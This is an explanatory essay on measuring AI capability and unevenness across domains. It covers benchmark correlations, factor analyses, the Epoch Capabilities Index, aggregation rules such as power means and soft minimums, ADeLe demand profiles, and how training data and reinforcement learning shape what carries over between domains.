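The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as its rank on another mathematics test.

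Some of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart. Shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 16 because older children have bigger feet and know more words, but the correlation would mostly disappear among children of exactly the same age.

The same thing can happen with models. Suppose three old models score 10%, 15% and 20% on one test, and 20%, 15% and 10% on another. Three new models score 80%, 85% and 90% on the first test, and 90%, 85% and 80% on the second. Within each generation, the best model on one test is the worst on the other, yet the ordinary correlation across all six models is 0.97. The rank correlation is 0.54, so Epoch AI's use of rank correlation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

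Epoch AI acknowledges this. Its data on METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common. The high correlations are good evidence that newer models are better at nearly everything that benchmarks test, but much weaker evidence about how two leading models released in the same month compare. Buyers and regulators often have to choose between or assess such models.

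### One factor or three

Factor analysis uses all the tests at once. The analyst starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and subtracts each test's average so that only the differences between models remain. The analyst then looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together.

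A test's loading on a factor measures how closely the two are related. If there is one factor and a test has a loading of 0.9, the factor accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the differences between models on that test. The rest is noise or something specific to the test. For three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the factor accounts for an average of 65% of the differences.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied this method to 29 models and 27 tasks. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word in a text), accounted for 82% of the differences between models. They concluded that the capabilities of language models are not one single ability.

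The evidence for exactly three factors was weak. The sample was small, and the three-factor model scored 0.70 on a common measure of fit, where researchers usually want at least 0.95. The factors also overlapped, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, so a more general factor could underlie them. Larger AI models in the sample tended to do better on all three factors. Instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, was associated with higher scores on reasoning but lower scores on language modelling.

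*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analyzed a much larger sample of 591 models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the differences between models. In people, the average correlation between cognitive tests is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40–50% of the differences.

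The tests were much more alike than those in a human intelligence battery, so the results are not enough to conclude that models are more general than people. Nine of the 12 used questions from a single collection of multiple-choice exams, MMLU. Three of those nine, which mixed subjects such as law, medicine and marketing, correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. None of the 12 tested spatial ability, and Ilić and Gignac accept that this narrow range may have inflated the general factor. None required an agent to carry out a long task either.

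The number of factors was also less clear than you would expect from the headline figure. Ilić and Gignac expected four groups of abilities under the general factor, but that structure did not work, and a single factor didn't fit well either. They settled on a general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading, with adjustments for pairs of tests that were especially similar.

The most recent of these large analyses, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), found a single factor in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. This factor accounted for 75% of the differences between models. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so the factor accounted for more than half of the differences on each one.

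The change from three factors to one is weak evidence that models have become more general, because the three studies used different models and tests. Haznitrama and colleagues think their result partly reflects a problem with benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

They therefore adapted three tests that psychologists use on people, including Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual puzzles. Across ten models, the combined score on the new tests correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks, but the image version of the Raven puzzles correlated at only 0.09. With so few models, this second figure is very uncertain. Still, it shows how a skill can be missing from a general factor because the analysis included no test of it.

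### "Claudiness"

Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, combines the tests into weighted sums called components. The first component is chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the data behind the ECI captured about half of the variation. All the benchmarks listed for it had positive weights of similar size, so the component was close to a plain average of their scores.

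The second component was much smaller, and borderline compared with what random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they did well for their general level on tests of office work, computer use and building factories in a video game. They scored low if they were relatively strong at questions about videos, visual physics problems and very difficult mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

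This small component matters for judging autonomy because the tests at its positive end require an agent to take many steps. GPT-5, which had the highest overall capability in the examples that Ho and colleagues list, was also the least Claude-like model. Its low score on this component doesn't mean it was bad at agentic work, because a model can also score low by being exceptionally good at mathematics and vision. But someone choosing an agent from overall scores alone would miss a difference that users had noticed.

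A large first component can arise in two ways. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" case, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

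If the deep explanation is right, a model with a high general score should do well on work that no developer had trained for, whereas under the contingent explanation the score would predict performance on that work poorly. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark and checking whether it correlates with the general component. The image puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues used come close to such a benchmark, and their low correlation slightly favours the contingent explanation. But many of the models had trouble reading the images, so the low correlation may mostly reflect poor vision.

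### Size, release date and the general factor

Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that factor analyses of language models leave out model size, and that the dominant general factor they find is largely a stand-in for size.

Kearns proposes an alternative statistical model in which an AI model's size influences several abilities, which in turn influence its scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, this statistical model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis and no longer had a dominant factor. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an earlier method based on the relation between size and performance.

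Size probably explains only part of the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) correlated 0.54 with the general factor, which corresponds to about 29% of the differences between models on that factor. If Kearns is right, models of similar size may differ in their strengths more than a general factor would suggest, but larger models are still better at many things, which is a kind of generality. Kearns's method is hard to apply to the leading commercial models because their developers generally don't publish the models' sizes.

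If release dates and size inflate the general factor, it should shrink when analysts compare only models from the same period. Krakauer (2026) made this comparison in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
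| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks that until early 2024 all developers were improving their models in much the same way, mainly by making them larger. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then pulled ahead on some tests but not others.

The last row is weak evidence for this because it has only four models. With four models, the first component always explains at least a third of the variation, and usually much more, even if the scores are random. Saturation could also explain the drop. When every new model scores close to 100% on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise and don't correlate with scores on other tests. Krakauer calls the results provisional. The row for 2023 and early 2024 is more informative because it shows that a strong general factor can appear among models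 released within about a year of each other.

### The same ranking with uneven abilities

All these methods compare models with one another. None of them can establish that a model is equally able in every domain, as an invented example shows:

| | Science questions | Short coding tasks | Long projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 40% | 5% |
| Model B | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Model C | 90% | 60% | 15% |
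| Skilled person | 60% | 70% | 80% |

Among the three models, every pair of tests has a correlation of exactly 1, so one factor accounts for all the differences between the models, and a single score per model is enough to rank them on every test. Yet model C answers 90% of the science questions and completes only 15% of the long projects. The analysis can't detect this gap because it first subtracts each test's average.

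The ECI handles the gap by giving the long projects a high difficulty. But a high difficulty can mean that the projects are hard for everyone or that models are weak at this kind of work, and the models' scores can't separate the two. Adding the skilled person does. The person finds the long projects easiest, and with the fourth row included, the correlation between science questions and long projects changes from 1 to about −0.7. (Comparing models with human norms one ability at a time is a further way to expose such gaps.)

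A reader of the index can recover part of a model's profile, because Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark. For model C, such curves would give a high score on science questions and a low one on long projects. An ECI value is therefore more useful to someone who looks up the expected scores on the benchmarks closest to the work they care about.

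### Four abilities and human test-takers

A problem like the one in the invented table occurs in practice. Most people score almost perfectly on some visual and abstract puzzles but little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models do the opposite, so no single scale can place both groups correctly.

An unofficial extension of the ECI, dated August 2026, therefore gives each test-taker four abilities and includes nine levels of human skill, from an average person to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability. The formula adds up the weighted abilities, subtracts the benchmark's difficulty and puts the result through the usual S-shaped curve. The names of the four abilities come from the benchmarks most closely tied to them:

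- fluid intelligence, from abstract and visual puzzles
- scientific knowledge and reasoning, from specialist questions and research-level mathematics
- agentic capabilities, from long software tasks and remote freelance work
- older question-answering, from tests that current models have mostly not taken

The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a single-ability one. It put the leading models above every human level in scientific knowledge, around the level of a skilled generalist in agentic work, and probably above the average person but below experts in fluid intelligence. A correlation between models can't reveal this kind of unevenness.

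The exact positions are much less certain than the general pattern. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The analysts had to assume, for instance, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently, especially on the agentic scale, which has few human measurements. In those four runs, the leading models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence.

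The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. This is plausible for an exam, where good general knowledge can compensate for mediocre reasoning, but less so for a long project, which may fail if the agent can't read a screen, however much science it knows. The analysts tried a version in which a task needs all its abilities at once, but they had too little data to get a stable solution.

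### Whether equal steps on the scale are equal gains

Even if one number ranked models perfectly, the distances between them might not mean anything. Lewis's *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* traces the problem to the curve used to convert scores into capability. With a logistic curve of slope 1, raising a score from 50% to 73% is the same gain in capability as raising it from 73% to 88%. With a straight line, the first gain would be about one and a half times the second.

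We can't tell from the data which curve is right. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted as well as the logistic curve. If the curve could have a different shape for each benchmark, the benchmark scores would determine only the order of the models. For example, models placed at 130, 140 and 150 could equally well be placed at 130, 133 and 150.

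Epoch AI, by contrast, describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. Ho and colleagues are more cautious about what a given score means, but they argue that many uses of the scale don't need an intuitive interpretation. They suggest expressing gains as a fraction of a familiar difference, such as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This gives people a reference point, but it doesn't answer Lewis's objection, because half of that difference might not be the same gain at both ends of the scale.

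The choice of curve matters little for broad comparisons, as Lewis accepts. The correlation between models' ECI values and their simple rank order is about 0.97. The harder problem is that developers design new benchmarks around what current models can almost do, so the meaning of "general capability" changes as the models do. If they add many difficult coding tests, a model strong at coding will rise on the index partly because the index now contains more coding.

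Lewis applies this to the apparent acceleration in AI progress in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. But reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new tests that suited them, in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, so they separated recent models more sharply. Anthropic has used the index to judge whether progress is accelerating, so it matters in practice whether the change is real.

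METR's time horizons also grew faster from 2024, but Lewis suspects the same cause, so they may not independently confirm the acceleration. Models were then moving from METR's very short SWAA tasks to the longer HCAST ones, which also separate models more sharply. He calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, and his results would also fit a real acceleration that the index measured correctly. Separately, Ho and colleagues found that when they ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average.

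The time horizon has a natural unit, but Lewis doubts that minutes measure capability any better. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 at 719. If capability rose in proportion to minutes, this update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. The increase is about 1.3 doublings, which seems a more reasonable way to count it, but that judgement is based on people's impressions of the two models, not the measurements.

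Lewis advises replacing questions about general capability with narrower ones wherever possible. Someone worried about AI and computer security, for example, could look at security tests, reported incidents and the price of insurance against attacks. These are all imperfect guides, but they concern security itself, whereas a five-point rise in the ECI could come from better performance in mathematics.

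## Peak, average and weakest domain

People who have a separate score for each domain often still have to make a single decision, such as whether to buy a model or let it run a project unsupervised. To do this they have to combine the scores, and different ways of combining them can lead to opposite decisions.

Take an invented model with a 50% time horizon of 480 minutes in security, 120 minutes in software and 2 minutes in computer use. With a slope of 0.6 in every domain, the time-horizon formula predicts these success rates on tasks that take a skilled person one hour:

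| Domain | 50% horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 480 minutes | 86% |
| Software | 120 minutes | 65% |
| Computer use | 2 minutes | 5% |

### Six summaries of one profile

| Summary | Result | Useful for | Can a strength make up for a weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 86% | Judging the model's best kind of work | Completely |
| Mean with weights of 50, 40 and 10 | 69% | Predicting results on a known mix of tasks | Yes, in proportion to the weights |
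| Plain mean | 52% | Predicting results on an equal mix | Yes, point for point |
| Geometric mean | 30% | Comparing models on balance as well as level | Partly |
| Weakest domain | 5% | Finding the worst result | No |
| One job that needs all three | 3% | Predicting results when every part must work | No |

A published average is a useful forecast only for someone whose work resembles the test's mix of tasks. An office that gives the model equal numbers of one-hour tasks from each domain can expect it to complete about 52 in every 100. If half the tasks are in security, 40% in software and 10% in computer use, the model should complete about 69. If 80% are in computer use and the rest are split equally between security and software, it should complete about 19.

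The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three success rates. A model with a 30% success rate in every domain would complete the three-part job as often as this one. Raising computer use from 5% to 10% adds less than two percentage points to the plain mean but almost eight to the geometric mean, so the geometric mean rises more when a model improves in a very weak domain.

Averaging the three horizons (480, 120 and 2 minutes) instead of the success rates gives an arithmetic mean of about 201 minutes. This makes a one-hour task look easy for the model, even though it fails 95% of one-hour computer tasks. The geometric mean of the horizons is 49 minutes.

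The choice of rule can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose a second model has a 30-minute horizon in every domain, and so succeeds at 35% of one-hour tasks in each. The first model scores higher on the peak (86% to 35%) and the plain mean (52% to 35%). The second scores higher on the geometric mean (35% to 30%) and the weakest domain (35% to 5%), and it completes the three-part job slightly more often (4% to 3%). The first model is the better choice for a security firm, and the second is better for a firm that needs modest competence in every domain.

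Most of these summaries are special cases of one formula, the power mean:

combined score = (*w*₁*x*₁ᵖ + *w*₂*x*₂ᵖ + *w*₃*x*₃ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

*x* is the score in each domain and *w* is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The number *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is 13% for the invented model. The result approaches the lowest score as *p* falls further and the highest as *p* rises far above 1.

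### When failures are not independent

Multiplying the three success rates to get 3% assumes that success in one part of the job is independent of success in the others. But the parts may share a cause of failure, such as a misunderstood instruction. If the model works alone and gets one attempt at each part, it can't complete the whole job more than 5% of the time, which is its success rate in its weakest domain, computer use. The rate for the whole job would be 5% if the model succeeded at the other two parts whenever it succeeded at computer use, and 0% if it never succeeded at all three together.

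Retries, workarounds and human help can all lift the model above that limit.

| Conditions | Success at the whole job |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each part | 3% |
| Up to five independent attempts at each part | 22% |
| Typed commands replace the mouse, so computer use becomes a software task | 36% |
| A person does the computer-use part | 55% |

The figure for retries is probably too optimistic. Someone or something has to recognise which attempt worked, and an agent may fail the same task every time, as GPT-5 often did. If the invented model's failures in computer use all recur on every attempt, retries won't help with those tasks.

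Agents often have workarounds, such as the Python scripts they could use on some of the original OSWorld tasks, so a low score for clicking and scrolling may understate what they can do on a computer. Human help raises the success rate most in this example, but the resulting 55% measures a person and a model working together rather than the model's general autonomy.

### Ten domains from human psychology

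Evaluators must choose which abilities to measure before they can combine the scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) selects abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. The paper defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its score gives ten points to each of ten domains, so a model gets 100% only if it passes the tests in all of them.

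| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

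These scores are out of date, but they show how the choice of summary affects the result. GPT-5's total was more than twice GPT-4's, yet both models' lowest score was zero, because neither could retain new information from one session to the next. The minimum and the geometric mean would therefore have been zero for both models and shown no progress, however much the other nine scores improved.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could mislead. A model that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, which would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing the score for every domain alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits the lowest domain score better than the plain sum they use.

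Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. A model that can't store memories may instead reread an entire codebase at the start of every session, and a model that recalls facts unreliably may look them up. They consider these workarounds brittle. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it won't scale to jobs that build up days or weeks of context. For measuring autonomy, though, a workaround that lasts as long as the job is as good as the missing ability. It misleads a tester who sees it succeed in a one-hour task and assumes it will keep working for a month.

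The score was not designed to measure how much work a model can do alone. Planning, for example, is worth only one point in 100. In a typical planning question, the model has to arrange a 14-day trip to three cities that fits the available flights and a meeting with a friend. GPT-5 earned that point, but arranging a trip in one answer is very different from managing a two-week project.

The method has other limits. It specifies types of task but no fixed set of questions, so people grade models by hand and may disagree. The lack of fixed questions does make it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact test. The examples are all in English. Hendrycks and colleagues also accept that other weights would be reasonable.

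### Rating what each question demands

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* compares a model's benchmark score to a high jumper's success rate. Knowing that an athlete cleared 85% of their jumps is of little use unless you also know how high the bar was, but if you know they can reliably clear two metres, you can predict how they will do at three.

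ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", rates how demanding each question is. The ADeLe Team released the method in March 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. The team wrote scoring guides for 18 demands, including reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of several sciences. Each question gets a level on every demand, and a language model can apply the guides to thousands of questions. The team then plots how often a model succeeds at each level of a demand. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which its success rate drops. The team compares these abilities with the demands of a new question to predict whether the model will answer it correctly.

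The team tested these predictions on 15 models, measuring the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted score than one it got wrong. A result of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Results ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 on new questions from familiar kinds of task, and from 0.73 to 0.85 on kinds of task the predictor had never seen. For GPT-4o, the result fell from 0.88 to 0.85. The small drop is good evidence that the profiles contain information that applies to new tests.

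The ADeLe Team also used the ratings to compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with the abilities their questions required. Nine benchmarks had no overlap between the two. The highest overlap was 40%, for a science benchmark called SciBench. A profile that relies on benchmark names could therefore include a "reasoning" score that mostly measures knowledge.

According to the team, ADeLe can also detect abilities that all models of a generation share or all of them lack, which factor analysis misses because it uses only the differences between models. ADeLe's demand levels come from the questions and don't depend on which other models took the test.

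One of the 18 demands, "volume", is the time a person would need for the task, and is close to METR's measure of task length. The team found that volume was very predictive, but that adding the other demands improved the predictions substantially. This supports the view that human time alone doesn't account for everything that makes a task hard for a model.

However, most of this evidence comes from the team that developed ADeLe, in a piece urging others to adopt it. The most advanced model in the published profiles is OpenAI's o1, and the team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. The team also found that the initial choice of abilities mattered little as long as the team then fitted a good predictive model. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that these 18 abilities are the real components of an AI model's performance. Performance on long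 projects is even harder to predict, because many of their demands become clear only after work begins.

### Eight abilities and a soft minimum

ADeLe's ratings do not specify how a model's abilities combine when a question needs several of them. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* proposes a rule that can range from full compensation, where strong abilities make up for weak ones, to a strict minimum, where the weakest ability determines the result.

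The researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate how much each of 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks demands each of 18 abilities, from 0 (not needed) to 5 (very high demand). The two models' ratings barely agreed on two of the abilities, so the researchers dropped those. The ratings for many of the remaining 16 tended to rise and fall together because hard questions often need several abilities at once. The researchers merged them into eight.

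For each ability that a question needs, the method subtracts the question's demand from the model's capability. The difference, *m*, is the model's margin. A soft minimum then combines the margins:

*z* = *α* − (1/*τ*) × ln(average of e^(−*τm*))

The logistic function turns *z* into a probability of success. The constant *α* (alpha) shifts every prediction up or down, and *τ* (tau) sets how much the weakest ability matters. When *τ* is close to 0, the rule averages the margins, and when *τ* is very large, it uses only the lowest one.

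The invented model can show how this works. Its margins on one-hour tasks, in the units of the time-horizon formula, are 1.8 in security, 0.6 in software and −2.9 in computer use. With *α* at zero, a question that needed all three would give these results:

| *τ* | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 45% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 8% |
| Very large | 5% |

Even at a moderate value of *τ*, the weakest ability largely determines the soft minimum. At *τ* = 1, the soft minimum equals the harmonic mean of the three success rates.

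The researchers chose *τ* = 1 after a test on 20 simulated agents whose abilities they had set. They generated answers for each agent and checked how well the method recovered its abilities. With *τ* at 1, the correlation between true and estimated abilities averaged 0.84 and was 0.76 for the worst-recovered ability. With plain averaging, the figures were 0.79 and 0.61. The simulated agents followed the same rule that the method is based on, so the test is good evidence that the method works if the rule is right. The study does not establish whether real tasks follow the rule.

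The study then profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI. Averaged over the six, the estimate was highest for factual memory (5.6) and lowest for object permanence (0.3), the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight. The leading systems stood out more for planning and control than for knowledge. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.3 on planning and simulating actions, while the next-best system scored 2.4.

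To find out which abilities matter at work, the researchers surveyed 410 employees. For each of their main activities, the employees chose five essential abilities and divided 100 points among them. The researchers used these points as weights in a power mean, normally with *p* = 0, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 work activities. When they varied *p*, it lost first place only in administration, at the setting that penalized weak abilities least. The choice of *p* mattered little here because one system was clearly the strongest overall and the others had similarly shaped profiles. It would matter much more when comparing two models with opposite strengths.

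The study's ranking of abilities is less certain than its ranking of systems. The researchers defined the levels separately for each ability and don't assume that level 4 in one is as demanding as level 4 in another. But their formula treats the levels as interchangeable, so part of the gap between factual memory and object permanence could come from how they wrote the scoring guides.

The profiles also describe models without tools, tested mostly on text. An agent's software could supply some of the missing abilities, for example by keeping track of objects the model can't currently see. The survey measured how important each ability is to people, not how much of it a task demands, and a task may rely heavily on memory without needing an unusually good one. The resulting scores can help an organisation choose what to try first, but they aren't probabilities of success.

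### What makes a model general

People use "general" in two senses, and a model can be general in one but not the other. The first requires a model to reach a minimum level on every kind of task. The 100% mark in *A Definition of AGI* works this way, since a model that fails in any domain can't reach it. The second depends on how many kinds of task a model can do and how varied they are. OpenAI's Charter is closer to this sense, because a system could outperform people at *most* economically valuable work and still be very bad at the rest.

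If mastering a domain means succeeding at half of its one-hour tasks, the hypothetical model has mastered two of the three domains. That makes it seem fairly general, but its success rate in its weakest domain is only 5%, and by that measure it is hardly general at all.

Both senses depend on how the tester divides up the work. If the tester splits computer use into browsing, spreadsheets and email, and the model does equally badly at each, it has mastered only two domains out of five, though the minimum stays at 5%. But adding an unrelated domain can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so a more thorough test will tend to make every model look less general.

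Chance also distorts the minimum more than the mean. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 50% in each of ten domains, and a tester gives it 20 tasks in each. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 33% on average, even though the model has no weak domain. The mean will still be close to 50%.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators should measure generality rather than intelligence. Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and AI don't agree on what intelligence is. Dhar and colleagues also compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles often treated as a test of intelligence, with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. The scores and ratings followed different patterns.

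They identify three assumptions behind intelligence testing: that we want systems that can do many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent this ability, and that some real inner property explains a model's success. They accept only the first, and defend this choice with the example of engineers designing a robot for handball, badminton and polo. An engineer who tests the robot only on handball and badminton may build one that fails at polo. One who looks for "athletic intelligence" may find that the sports make conflicting demands. One who works on all three sports needs neither the second assumption nor the third.

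This story shows that someone can pursue breadth without believing in a general ability. It doesn't show that no such ability exists, because the conflict between the sports is a premise of the story. The strong correlations between benchmarks are at least some evidence for a shared cause. Predicting performance on an untested task also requires some assumption about what carries over to it, which is why ADeLe describes tasks by their underlying demands.

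Dhar and colleagues define generality as a model's expected performance over a range of tasks, weighted by how often each occurs. This is the weighted mean again, so the invented model's generality is 52% or 69%, depending on the mix of work. They accept that an average can't distinguish a model that fails only the hardest tasks from one that fails trivial ones, so they also measure how widely a model's successes are spread over levels of difficulty. They count a model as more general if this spread is small, meaning that it does well up to some level of difficulty and poorly beyond it.

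This second measure can give a weaker model a higher score than a stronger one. Suppose one model succeeds at everything up to difficulty 1 and fails at everything harder, while another succeeds at everything up to difficulty 10 and fails beyond that. Under its formula, the weaker model has a generality of about 3.5 and the stronger one about 0.11. The measure therefore makes sense only alongside a model's overall level, or for comparing models of similar ability. It also has no term for the domain, so it can't distinguish a model that fails hard tasks in every field from one that fails in a single field whose tasks are all hard.

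They also argue that testing more independent tasks makes an estimate of average performance more reliable. This is true, but extra questions from the same few domains are a poor substitute for new domains. A thousand questions each in security, software and computer use would give precise scores in those three domains but only weak evidence about the model's ability in law.

### When the user can't tell where the model fails

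The value of a good average depends on whether users know where a model is weak. Suppose the invented model gets an equal mix of one-hour tasks from the three domains, each success is worth $100 and each unnoticed failure costs $150. A user who gives it every task loses about $20 per task on average. A user who knows where it is weak gives it only the security and software tasks, and gains about $25 per task averaged over the whole mix, counting the withheld tasks as $0.

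*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) turns this idea into an economic model. Gans compares an AI system to a bridge whose pylons are the tasks it knows how to do. For a task between two pylons, the system has to guess from what it knows on either side, and the guess becomes less reliable as the pylons get farther apart.

A benchmark that gives each area of work equal weight can overstate a system's reliability if users' tasks fall mostly in areas where its knowledge has wide gaps. Suppose half of a bridge's spans are two metres long and half are eight. An engineer who counts each span once calculates an average of five metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. If the longest safe average for that person is six metres, the engineer will wrongly judge the bridge safe.

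In the full version, Gans places the known tasks at random along a line, with an average density of *λ* (lambda). The gaps between them have an average length of 1/*λ*, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap that is twice as long on average, because long gaps take up more of the line. The expected error within a gap is one-sixth of its length, so users face an average error of 1/(3*λ*), double the expected error in a gap of average length.

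The benefit of using the system for a task is 1 − error/*q*, where *q* is the largest error at which using it is still worthwhile. Someone who doesn't know the error in advance should use the system only if the average error, 1/(3*λ), is no more than *q*. If the average error equals *q*, this user gains nothing on average, but under Gans's formulas, a user who knows the error before each task would use the system for about 62% of tasks and get about a third of the benefit of a perfect system. Gans shows that such a user always gains something, however large the average error, because some tasks lie close to a pylon.

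Improving the system doesn't remove the unevenness in this model. Doubling the number of pylons shrinks the spans to one and four metres. Every crossing is safer, but the longer spans still make up 80% of the distance. A developer can instead aim new training data at the largest gaps, or give users a reliable warning when the system is likely to be wrong.

Gans's theoretical model doesn't estimate how large these effects are in real systems. It assumes that tasks lie along a single line and that known tasks are scattered at random, but developers choose much of what they train on. The size of the benchmark error also depends on how the benchmark samples its tasks. A benchmark that drew tasks at random from users' work would avoid the engineer's mistake.

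A domain profile gives users part of the information they need. In the invented example, knowing three numbers was enough to turn a loss into a gain. But many of the gaps Gans has in mind are between tasks that look alike, where a small change in wording or context is the difference between a correct answer and a confident mistake. The invented model fails about one in seven security tasks, and users can't tell which ones from its security score of 86%. They would have to learn that from experience, which Gans finds is slow when tasks can differ in many ways.

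## Why models become uneven and whether gains carry over

Two models can get the same low score in a domain for different reasons. One may have had little training in that kind of work, while the other is well trained but has poor tools. A user can often fix the tools, but the first model needs more training. The cause of an improvement also affects whether it carries over to other domains. A better spreadsheet tool won't improve a model's security work, but better reasoning might.

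### Uneven training data

Researchers often attribute jaggedness to training data without testing the idea. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, OpenAI's models did relatively well on general creative questions, while Anthropic's did relatively well on scientific ones. The researchers thought this difference probably came from the companies' data or model designs, but their experiment couldn't separate the two.

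Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, changed the data directly. They used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and four text-based environments: shopping on a website, household chores, laboratory experiments, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. One copy of the model first studied example runs of shopping, chores and laboratory work, and the other copy did not. Both then trained on shopping alone, which changed their success rates in other environments:

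| Tested on | Without the early examples | With the early examples |
|---|---|---|
| Household chores (in the examples) | 25.8% → 10.8% | 21.9% → 17.0% |
| Sokoban (not in the examples) | 12.5% → 12.8% | 14.1% → 9.0% |

The examples helped the model keep the skill they covered but made the skill they left out easier to lose. A gap in the data can therefore make a model uneven later, when a developer trains it for something else. The success rates were low and came from one small model, so the size of the effect may differ in leading models.

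### Rewards that a program can check

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and learns from the results. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an openly available coding model, on 1,700 tasks in this way. The process has five steps:

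1. The developer picks a task that a program can check. In 1,000 of these tasks, the model had to change a real codebase, and automated tests checked both the new feature and the old ones.
2. The model attempts the same task several times, in this case eight.
3. The checking program gives each attempt a reward. An attempt that passed 3 of the 12 tests for a new feature got 0.25. One that passed all 12 but broke an old feature got 0.
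4. The training software compares the attempts. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Four attempts with rewards of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 would get about −1.26, −0.63, +0.63 and +1.26.
5. The software adjusts the model so that the actions in attempts with positive numbers become more likely and those in attempts with negative numbers less likely. It then moves on to new tasks.

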